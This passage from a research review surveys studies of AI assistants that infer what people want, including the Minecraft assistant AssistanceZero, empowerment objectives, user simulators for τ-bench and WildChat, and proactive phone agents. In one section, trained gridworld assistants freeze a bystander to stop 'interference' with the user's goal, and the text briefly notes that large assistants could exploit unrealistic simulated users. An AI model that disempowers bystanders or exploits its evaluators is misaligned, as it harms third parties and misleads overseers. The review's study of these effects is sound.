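The main simulation compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained roughly the way companies train language models. The first learned to predict what a builder would do next and acted when it was confident. The second was the same assistant after further training to imitate the experienced human helper.

| Assistant | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
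|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2% |
| Imitates a human helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

The imitating assistant is a weak stand-in for a commercial product. It learned from only nine episodes of the human helper, though the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings to find the best-performing one.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. They did the other four in varying order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced player who could not see the blueprint. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the experienced player. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded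 to corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often broke the other wrong ones too.

This is good evidence of transfer from simulated to real people. The assistant had trained with a program built from recordings of five people, and it helped sixteen people build houses that were not in its training set. The participants' goals were less realistic, because they copied an assigned blueprint and by the last round had built the same house four times. Someone designing their own house would still be making decisions, and might change their mind after seeing what the assistant had built.

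### What 10^400 possible goals means

Ten block types in 400 positions give $10^{400}$ possible structures. If all of them were equally likely, the entropy of the goal would be $400 \times \log_2 10$, or about 1,329 bits. The entropy bound would then be useless, since it would allow over 1,300 wrong offers in a task that takes a person about 245 actions. Each block would also be independent of all the others, so an assistant that had watched the person finish nine tenths of the house would know nothing about the last tenth. Its guess about any block would be right one time in ten, but it needs to be right more than half the time, so it would do best never to place a block. AssistanceZero's 26% is therefore evidence that the goals are nowhere near equally likely.

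Real houses are regular. A simple house might have one of seven lengths, seven widths and six heights, one of nine materials each for the floor, walls and roof, and one of four roof shapes. That makes about 860,000 possible houses, so even if all of them were equally common, the entropy would be about 20 bits. Real houses also have windows, porches and odd decorations, but it would take a great many of these to reach 1,329 bits.

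The regularity lets the assistant infer what many blocks are made of from one observation. Suppose the walls are either all stone or all wood, with equal probability. Placing a stone block is equally likely to gain or lose a point, so the assistant should wait. Once the person places one stone block in a wall, the assistant can be fairly confident that the other hundred should be stone too.

The scoring also helps. Each block is scored separately, so the network can make a prediction for each position without comparing whole houses. An assistant that is sure about the walls but not the roof can still earn points by building the walls. Many real tasks can't be divided this way. A program with nine correct lines out of ten may not run, and a flight to the right city on the wrong day is of little use.

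All the goals also share one known format, a grid of blocks. The network can give some probability to any such grid, so no structure is strictly missing the way the green gem was. But no grid can represent that the person wants to build the roof without help, or hasn't decided yet. AssistanceZero is therefore strong evidence that an assistant can succeed even with a large number of possible goals, but the study did not test goals outside that format.

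### Proposing goals from what the person has done

People watching someone act think of a few goals that fit, then drop the ones that stop making sense, rather than considering everything the person might want. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into an open-ended version of SIPS, the program that infers goals by simulating planners. The paper tests it on the game of spelling words with blocks, but without a list of candidate words. The goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which allowed between 145 and 807 words, depending on the blocks.

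After each move, the program does the following:

1. It looks at the letters the person has stacked and proposes words that would complete them, using statistics on which letters follow which in English. After "ink", it might propose "pink".
2. For each proposed word, it simulates how someone would have planned to spell it from the beginning. It multiplies the word's prior by the probability of those plans and of every move so far.
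3. It divides the result by the probability of proposing that word, so that a word gains no extra weight just because the letter statistics suggest it often.
4. As in the original SIPS, it updates the weights of its earlier candidates and keeps a few, favouring the heaviest.

Suppose the person now puts the T block on top of the P block. The letters "ink" still suggest "pink", but someone spelling "pink" would have no reason to cover the P, so that word becomes much less likely.

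The second step can get around the problem of the missing gem, because the program evaluates even a goal that is added late against everything the person has done. The assistant only has to propose the goal while there is still time to help.

One hundred people watched towers being built and typed their guesses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how much the probabilities from each method overlapped with people's guesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new program scored 0.33 to 0.36, depending on how many candidates it kept. Exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and proposing words without checking them against the moves scored 0.30 to 0.32. These differences are small, but the results were clearer on puzzles like the "pink" example, where both people and the program were considerably more accurate than proposals alone. The program was about as accurate as exact inference overall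 and used a fraction of the computation.

The program also made some of the same mistakes as people. After a misleading start, both held on to words such as "atom" and "custom" for too long. This makes the program a better model of an onlooker, but it would make an assistant less useful. The proposals also depend on knowledge of what usually goes together, which is easy to get for English spelling. In a kitchen, an assistant would need to know that a person who has just boiled a kettle may want tea. For most everyday tasks, the obvious source of such knowledge is a language model.

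### A changing list of goals in plain language

Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how assistance games could train language models. Messages would replace moves, and a large collection of written task descriptions would replace the blueprints. One language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the task was complete. For a programming assistant, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user, to give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed. They expect such training to encourage the assistant to ask clarifying questions. However, the collection of tasks would still be a list written in advance.

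Ma and colleagues apply assistance games to language models without a fixed list. In their Open-Universe Assistance Games, the hidden goal is a set of plain-language goals that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation, and the reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied. Exact inference is impossible because there is no end to the sentences that could describe a goal. Their method, GOOD (GOals from Open-ended Dialogue), uses existing language models to approximate it:

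1. After each exchange, a model proposes several new lists of goals. They can include things the person has not mentioned but might want.
2. A model removes lists that have become irrelevant, repetitive or unsafe.
3. A model compares pairs of lists and picks the one that fits the conversation better. The winner gets two winning points and the loser two losing points. If both lists fit equally well, each gets one winning point, and if both fit equally badly, each gets one losing point.
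4. GOOD estimates each list's true win rate from these points, and counts a list as certain if the estimate is at least 85% and its variance is low.
5. The assistant acts on the certain lists and can ask about the others.

The estimate starts each list with one winning and one losing point. A list with three outright wins and no losses therefore has a win rate of 7/8, or 87.5%, and passes. A list with one outright loss needs eight wins to pass.

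A list's win rate only measures how it does against its rivals, so an 85% win rate does not mean that the list has an 85% chance of being what the person wants. If every list is wrong, the least wrong one may still win most of its comparisons. GOOD partly protects against this by letting the model rate both lists as unlikely and by keeping one permanent entry, like the "something else" option in the hallway, for a goal that nobody has described yet.

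Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions, averaging over three runs. When the correct answer was among the candidates, pairwise comparison picked it every time, while asking a model directly for the best answer or for probabilities worked 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, the correct answer could be missing, and pairwise comparison scored 33%, compared with 27% to 34% for the direct methods. The better ranking method therefore gave almost no advantage in that case. In open-ended deployment, GOOD's success is likely to depend mostly on the candidates it proposes.

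The full GOOD system had to fill a shopping basket, direct a simulated household robot, write Python functions and fix a few reported bugs in existing software. Ma and colleagues compared it with one assistant that had the whole conversation and another that had only a summary. In each domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat both assistants on task performance, at a somewhat higher cost per round. Its advantage was larger in household and coding tasks than in shopping, where many baskets would suit the same customer.

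"At least one version" is a generous standard. The researchers tried seven versions of GOOD, combining its two ranking methods with different language models, but only one version of each competitor, so GOOD had more chances to come out ahead by luck. GOOD also scored far higher on interpretability, but the scoring rules penalised any assistant that did not display its goals, and neither competitor displayed them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is by design.

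All the users were simulated by a language model, which answered the assistant's questions according to a written profile. Such users may be easier to help than real ones. One profile describes Zoe, a busy marketing manager who is allergic to nuts and loves lemon drizzle cake. The simulated user was instructed not to reveal these preferences too quickly, so the assistant's list of goals changed during the conversation even though Zoe's preferences did not. The experiment therefore tests whether GOOD can gradually uncover a fixed goal, which is easier than following someone who changes their mind. Some of the coding profiles were more specific and gave the function's name, inputs and error handling from the start.

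Language models also judged the results. In a small check, online participants rated some of the same baskets and robot actions, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the robot. This supports using a model to judge whether a basket fits a written profile, but the check didn't test whether the shopper would have wanted the items.

### Widening the person's options

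Any assistant that infers goals can fail if the person's actual goal is not among those it considers. Another group of researchers tries to avoid this problem by having the assistant increase the person's control over what happens next. In the hallway, unlocking the east wing helps even the person who was only walking to the window.

The usual measure of this control is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions could carry about the future state of the world. For example, someone who can choose freely among eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits of empowerment, while someone whose actions don't affect the outcome has zero.

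Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants to increase what they call effective empowerment. It measures the influence of the person's actual behaviour, where the original definition considers the most influential behaviour possible:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, I(a_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the person's action in state $s_t$, $s^+$ is a state some way into the future, and $\gamma$ gives less weight to later steps. The mutual information $I$ is how much one learns about the future by knowing the action. If a person is equally likely to try either of two doors, $I$ is one bit when the doors open into different rooms and zero when both are locked. The assistant estimates $I$ by comparing predictions of the future made with and without knowledge of the person's action, and it learns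 to act in ways that increase the difference.

Myers and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions and with a long enough horizon, the person's average reward is at least a fixed multiple of the square root of their effective empowerment. One assumption is that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world. This is much like assuming that all $10^{400}$ block structures are equally likely to be the house someone wants. If people's goals cluster on a few states, an assistant that keeps every option open may neglect the options people want.

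In a gridworld where an assistant moves blocks out of a simulated person's way, the new method did as well as AvE, an earlier empowerment method, when there were two blocks. With five or more blocks, the new method earned much higher rewards than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The researchers also paired the assistants with a simulated cook that imitated human play in Overcooked. The table shows the average reward.

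| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The empowerment assistant was the only one that clearly did better than random moves. In one game it waited for the cook to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Adding to the cook's pot increased the effect of the cook's action but may not have been the quickest way to make soup.

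Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people, and they describe how it could go wrong. People often pursue a goal by giving up other possibilities, which an assistant that maximises empowerment counts as a loss. For example, a couple who have a child will have fewer choices of holiday destination, but nobody would want an assistant that tried to preserve their options by discouraging them from having children.

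### Stopping at the next decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming assistants that suggest the next piece of code. These assistants often start well but continue past the point where the programmer has a decision to make. Programmers gain little influence over the program by writing the next few words themselves when those words are predictable, so the paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable part and stop.

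The method takes a finished program, cuts it off at a random point, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the text that follows is. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. For example, if the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60, the first three have a combined probability of 0.90, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.54. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to stop after three.

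Ellis and colleagues tested assistants on 554 competition problems, with a language model playing the programmer. Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% compared with a baseline trained on continuations of the same programs without the stopping rule. In the main test, the model playing the programmer had also written the training programs, so its habits were unusually easy to predict. Empower still had the highest success rate when a different model played the programmer.

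Eighteen people then tried to solve an assigned Python problem, first alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was a language model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
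| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference for Empower was statistically significant. Slightly fewer participants (61%) found its suggestions more relevant, and that result was not significant. Although Empower had a higher acceptance rate, people accepted only about 17 of its suggestions, compared with 21 from the untrained model. Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, so people probably got much less code from it. They seem to have liked it because it interrupted them less and left them less to clean up. It's unclear from these measures whether it helped anyone finish sooner. The study also didn't compare Empower with an untrained model that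 made equally short suggestions, so brevity may explain part of the preference.

In the simulation, Ellis and colleagues used a threshold that corresponds to a total probability of about 80%. People in a pilot study tended to prefer one that corresponds to about 6%, which lets the assistant write much further ahead. The general approach carried over from simulated to real programmers, but with the simulated setting, the assistant would have stopped writing much sooner than people wanted.

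It is also debatable how much of Empower's success is due to empowerment. The method never calculates how much influence the programmer has later. It uses the predictability of the text as a rough upper limit on the influence of writing it, so in practice it completes whatever the model can predict with confidence. The predictive assistant in the Minecraft study also acted only on confident predictions of the builder's next move, and it built just 2% of the house. Finishing someone's line of code saves them typing, but a helper in a shared world is often more useful working on a different part of the task.

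### Influence over the wrong things, and over other people

Empowering one person can take control away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, an assistant and a bystander in a small gridworld with movable boxes. They trained assistants with different abilities either to empower the user or to infer and serve the user's goal. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

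| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The harm was common under both kinds of training, but the assistants that inferred goals caused more of it once they became powerful. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal, and that freezing the bystander removed the interference. Training an assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's influence in 52% of the layouts where the bystander had previously lost out, but the user reached fewer goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a measure that fairly combines the power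 of a whole population, and argues that the information-theoretic definition of empowerment has no clear connection with achieving goals.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved that the connection can fail completely. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and the assistant chooses what the person can control:

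- Seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment.
- Controls that can achieve any of the four goals. The person can achieve one of them at any of the three steps, or none at all, which makes 13 possible outcomes, or 3.7 bits.

An assistant that maximises empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it would choose the switches, and the person would never achieve anything. Effective empowerment avoids this mistake because someone pursuing one of the four goals has no reason to touch the switches, and so has no actual influence through them.

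Measuring a person's actual influence creates a different problem. Suppose a person has two possible goals and a button for each, and each button works 90% of the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate that an observer of the outcome learns 0.9 bits about which goal the person was pursuing. If someone swaps the wires, the person gets the wrong result 90% of the time and never gets the right one, but the outcome still carries 0.9 bits. When people pursue each goal in a fixed way, this figure equals the actual influence of their actions, so effective empowerment is the same for the working buttons and the swapped ones. A person who noticed the swap would press the other button, so the danger is greatest where people can't easily tell what went wrong.

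Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that measuring how likely the person would be to achieve each goal, if they pursued it, does detect both failures. An assistant needs a list of the person's possible goals to calculate this measure.

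## Language-model assistants tested with simulated users and with people

Users can ask an assistant that converses in ordinary language for anything they can put into words, so it isn't limited to a list of gems or a grid of blocks. But training such an assistant can take a hundred thousand conversations, and few researchers can pay people to hold that many. Most instead use a user simulator, a program that plays the user. Today it is usually a language model that reads a description of what the user wants and writes the user's messages.

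Testing with simulated users has a similar problem to testing in the small domains. The conversation is open-ended, but the user is still a model with a goal that the researcher chose in advance. The simulator replaces the Boltzmann formula used to model people in the gridworlds, and its errors are harder to see. Anyone can tell from the formula that it treats slips as independent, but a language model imitating a customer can write messages that each look right and still be wrong about how customers usually behave.

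### Customers who are too easy to help

τ-bench is a widely used test of customer-service assistants in which a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase. The assistant can look up and change records but has to follow the company's policy. An automatic check compares the final records with the correct ones. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customers in all 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The assistant was nearly always GPT-5.2.

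In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the assistant asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in a full sentence and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. The averages show the same difference:

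| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues combined many such comparisons into a likeness score from 0 to 100, which is the average of six parts. Four parts compare behaviour: writing style, how the customer gives information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. For each feature, with a value of $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, the score is

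$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

GPT-4o's politeness therefore scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. The fifth part compares how often the assistant succeeded on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the assistant afterwards.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Writing style accounts for about two fifths of this gap and the ratings for almost another quarter. DeepSeek-V3.1 came fairly close to people in how it reacted to problems and how often the assistant succeeded. The behaviour scores come from counting words and patterns, so they detect unnatural style better than unnatural decisions. Except among OpenAI's GPT models, more capable models were not reliably more lifelike. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, for example, while the much newer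 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

The assistant passed the automatic check in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It passed more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, at a rate of up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues describe these simulators as an "easy mode". A customer who volunteers every detail and stays patient leaves the assistant little to infer, so a test with such customers provides little evidence of how well the assistant infers goals.

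Simulators also rated the assistant too highly. On a three-step scale of how human the assistant seemed, GPT-5.1's average rating was 1.11 steps higher than people's, although it rated task success slightly lower than they did. The automatic check often disagreed with people too. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those that passed. People may have been wrong in some of these cases, since they can't see whether the assistant changed the right record, but later audits also found errors in the benchmark's tasks and scoring.

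Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulated user behave more like a person by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Correcting one habit can therefore make another worse, although this was a single prompt with a single model and a better prompt might succeed.

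The people in this study were also playing a role. An instruction sheet gave them a customer's name, orders and wishes, and they had no parcel of their own to return. The researchers then used a language model to screen the conversations, and kept only those where it rated the participant as having played the role well and answered the survey responsibly. The score of 92.7 therefore describes people who acted an assigned role conscientiously. Customers with a real problem may be less patient and less organised. If so, the simulators are even further from real use than the scores indicate.

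### Errors that change direction with difficulty

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the error introduced by simulated users differs between tasks, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. They ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant. They then chose three tasks at each possible success rate, from zero to five successes in five runs, and had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customers in these 18 tasks.

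The assistant's average success rate was 50% with simulated customers, because of how the researchers had chosen the tasks, and 45.2% with participants in the United States. The gap was larger at some levels of difficulty. On the tasks where the assistant had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. Where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0% of them. The simulation made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones look too easy. Across the countries, it also made the easiest tasks look too easy.

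Part of this pattern follows from the method. The success rate with people can't be lower than a simulated rate of zero or higher than a simulated rate of 100%. Chance also contributes, because an assistant that succeeds 20% of the time on a task will fail five times in a row 33% of the time, and the task will then count as impossible. The result at the 60% level is better evidence, because the error could have been in either direction, but it comes from only three tasks. Zhou and colleagues partly avoided the problem by defining a task's difficulty as the average over all their simulators.

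Seshadri and colleagues measured the typical error as the average absolute gap between the simulated and human success rates across the six levels. The table shows the results for participants aged 18 to 34, with about 40 people in each group.

| Participants | Average gap, in percentage points | Success rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
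| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American groups was significant once the researchers included all ages and accounted for education and experience with AI. The assistant succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the latter group had only 22 people. The Standard American English speakers were white and the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other possible differences between them. If the true rates are 11.2 points apart, any single simulated success rate is wrong by at least 5.6 points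 for one of the groups.

The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. With simulated customers, they blamed the assistant for 48.9% of the failures and the customer for 40.0%. With people, they blamed the assistant for 24.5% and the customer for 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the assistant's errors and neglect misunderstandings with the customer. But some of the human errors may come from the role-play. One instruction sheet describes a customer with only $1,131 left on their card, who first wants to split the payment, then to cancel the most expensive item, then to switch everything to the cheapest options, and finally to cancel the whole order. A participant has to remember this list, while a real customer in that position would already know what they wanted.

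The choice of simulator also changed the results. On all 115 retail tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Asking GPT-4o to be less polite moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level, but many would have moved in a simple repeat, since a task with a true success rate of 60% gives exactly three successes in five runs only 35% of the time. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and city shrank the average gap for Indian participants by 7.9 points, while the same approach with Kenyan names widened the gap for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

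### Training against a simulated user

An unrealistic customer in a test produces a misleading score. In training, it can produce an assistant that has learned to help the wrong kind of user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured this by training copies of one assistant that differed only in the simulator they practised with. The source of realistic behaviour was WildChat, a collection of conversations that real people had with ChatGPT models. Training worked as follows:

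1. A language model read a real WildChat conversation and summarised what the user wanted.
2. A simulator received this summary and talked with the assistant for up to five exchanges. The assistant saw only the messages.
3. Two other language models, which also saw the summary, scored the conversation from 0 to 10 for how well the assistant had helped.
4. The assistant learned by trial and error to get higher scores, over roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

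All the main simulators started from the same language model. The simplest was told to role-play a user with the given goal and wrote every message itself. A second version began each conversation with a real user's first message. A third also received a randomly chosen personality, such as that of an impatient user or one who makes many typing errors. For the fourth, the researchers trained the model further (fine-tuned it) to predict what WildChat users wrote, and it too began with real first messages.

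They tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat users that they had kept out of training. Each request has a checklist of about 11 items, on average, that a good answer should satisfy. Three other language models judged the answers, and the table shows the results. The assistant in the last row practised without a simulator, writing one reply at a time to real WildChat conversations.

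| What the assistant practised with | Checklist items satisfied | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.1% | – |
| Role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real first messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| The same, with varied personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Simulator fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

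Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants picked a topic from a list, so the goal was partly their own. For at least five turns, they compared replies from two assistants, chose the better one and continued from it. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57% with the assistant trained with the role-player.

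Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when the same role-player served as the test user. A researcher who ran only that test would have reported a large improvement that people couldn't detect. Self-play agents in Overcooked failed in the same way when paired with people. In both cases, training with a model of recorded human behaviour helped.

Fine-tuning may not account for the whole difference in the human study, because the fine-tuned simulator started from real opening messages while the role-player wrote its own. On WildBench, real openings alone raised the share of satisfied checklist items by 3.0 points, out of a total difference of 7.9 between the two simulators, so more than a third of the advantage may come from the openings. The fine-tuned simulator still did better than role-players given real openings, but no people tested the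 assistants trained with those role-players.

The benefit also depended on the kind of request. In creative writing, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist items than the one trained with the simplest role-player. The difference was 11.8 points in role-playing and 10.2 in editing, but it was not statistically significant in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest this is because a maths problem has the same right answer however the user phrases it, while success in creative writing depends on following what the user wants. If so, tests with checkable answers, which are the easiest to run, are the least likely to reveal a bad simulator. The people in the study did only writing tasks, where the gap is largest, so 58% is probably not typical of all requests.

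Making the role-player larger didn't significantly improve the assistant, even when the researchers switched to a newer model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a language model). The assistant did improve with a larger fine-tuned simulator, satisfying 60.7% of the checklist items when the simulator had 7 billion parameters, 61.5% with 14 billion and 64.8% with 32 billion. A more capable role-player may write more fluently without writing more like a user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model predicts real users' messages more accurately.

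The last row of the table suggests that real human data may matter more than simulation. The assistant trained on real conversations without a simulator did as well on WildBench as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Training on real conversations is an advantage on WildBench, which also asks for a single reply to a real conversation. In longer conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did better, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. The researchers didn't compare the two assistants in tests with people.

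All the assistants were small. The main ones had 3 billion parameters, and a repeat with 1.5-billion-parameter assistants produced the same ranking on WildBench. Commercial assistants are far larger and have already learned from large amounts of human feedback, so they may gain less from a realistic simulator. They may also be better at exploiting an unrealistic one. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

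### Lifelike for which task?

The results of Zhou and colleagues and of Suh and colleagues seem to conflict. One of the 31 simulators that played τ-bench customers was UserLM-8B, which other researchers had fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat. It scored 62.0 for likeness, tying for 23rd place. Suh and colleagues used the same general recipe, also with WildChat, and their simulator trained the best assistant. This doesn't necessarily mean that a simulator can be good for training without resembling people, because the details point to a different explanation.

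WildChat users type their own requests into a chatbot, whereas a τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed script with names, order numbers and conditions. UserLM-8B played this role badly. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, and its messages contained an average of 4.8 names, numbers or codes, compared with 2.6 for people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the assistant's low success with such specialised simulators to the simulators' difficulty in following complex roles, and Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator to struggle with long instructions too. In ordinary chat, their fine-tuned simulator, which trained the best assistant, was more lifelike than the role-players on six of nine measures, including message length, typing errors and when it ended the conversation, with no clear winner on the other three.

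The likeness score also includes things that may not matter for training. One sixth of it depends on how the simulator rates the assistant, whereas Suh and colleagues used separate judges for that. UserLM-8B scored very poorly on how it gave information (50.8) but third-highest of all 31 simulators on its reactions to problems (80.0). An assistant might learn more from a simulated user who gets annoyed in realistic ways than from one who says "please" at the right rate. Suh and colleagues compared their nine measures with the quality of the trained assistants. Similarity in message length, in meaning and in when the user stopped roughly matched the assistants' ranking, but similarity in word length and capitalisation did not.

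Size is a less convincing explanation. UserLM-8B has 8 billion parameters and the main simulator of Suh and colleagues has 14 billion. But Qwen2.5-7B, a slightly smaller model without such fine-tuning, scored 69.5 in the customer-service study, and training with the 7-billion-parameter version of the fine-tuned simulator still produced a better assistant than training with any role-player. The difference in task explains more. A simulator that learned from people's chats models chatting well, but its developer has to check it again before using it to play an airline passenger. Neither study ran a direct test, which would train customer-service assistants with both kinds of simulator and then let customers use them.

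### Simulated users who haven't asked for anything

In all these conversations, the user speaks first. A proactive assistant offers help or acts without being asked, so it has to infer the person's goal from what they are doing and decide when to interrupt. Testing one requires a simulated user that has a task to do.

Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, built PARE, a simulated phone, for this purpose. The assistant might see a half-finished shopping list and a message from a flatmate saying they are out of soap, and offer to add soap to the list. The simulated user has to open apps and move from screen to screen as a person would, and sees only the beginning of a new email in a notification. The assistant sees everything the user does, can read the whole email, and can use any app directly. It watches until it has a proposal, then carries it out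 if the user accepts or goes back to watching if the user refuses.

The benchmark has 143 tasks, which a language model drafted and the researchers checked. GPT-5-mini simulated the user. The table shows some of the results, averaged over four attempts at each task.

| Assistant | Tasks completed | Completed in all four attempts | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
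| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 18.2% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 17.5% | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 6.3% | 20.5% | 63.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 0.7% | 14.2% | 17.6% |

Newer models have replaced the strongest of these, so the scores no longer show what the best assistants can do. The differences between the columns are more informative. Qwen's proposals were accepted almost as often as Gemini 3 Flash's, but Qwen completed fewer than half as many tasks, so its main weakness was carrying out the plan. Claude and Gemini 3 Flash completed the same number of tasks, but Gemini made proposals about one and a half times as often. Under the rule for offers that may burden the user, Claude's proposals are worth making on average if the harm from an unwanted one is less than 3.6 times the benefit of a wanted one. For Gemma, the harm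 must be less than about a fifth of the benefit.

Timing caused many of the problems. In 74.7% of cases, the simulated user ignored Gemma's proposal and looked for more information, for example by opening an email that the assistant had already read. For Claude, the figure was 17.8%. An assistant that can read more than the user may identify the goal correctly but make its offer before the user has any reason to accept it. The gridworld helpers never had this problem because the person in those experiments always knew the goal.

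The acceptance rates depend heavily on GPT-5-mini, which was told to be strict and reject vague proposals. Nathani and colleagues report that the assistants ranked the same with other language models as the user, which makes it less likely that one simulator's quirks decided the order. This is weaker evidence that the ranking would hold with real people, because the models may share habits, as the excessive politeness of the τ-bench customers suggests. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users don't get tired or differ in how much they trust an assistant.

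Trust is central to Proactivity-Gym, which Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*. Its ten scenarios cover both work, such as research, and everyday tasks, such as shopping. Each lasts 7 to 10 simulated days, and later events depend on what the user and the assistant did earlier. Each scenario has three versions of the simulated user, who differ in how much they let the assistant do by itself. For one task a user may want the assistant only to prepare material, for another to make a suggestion, and for a third to act without asking.

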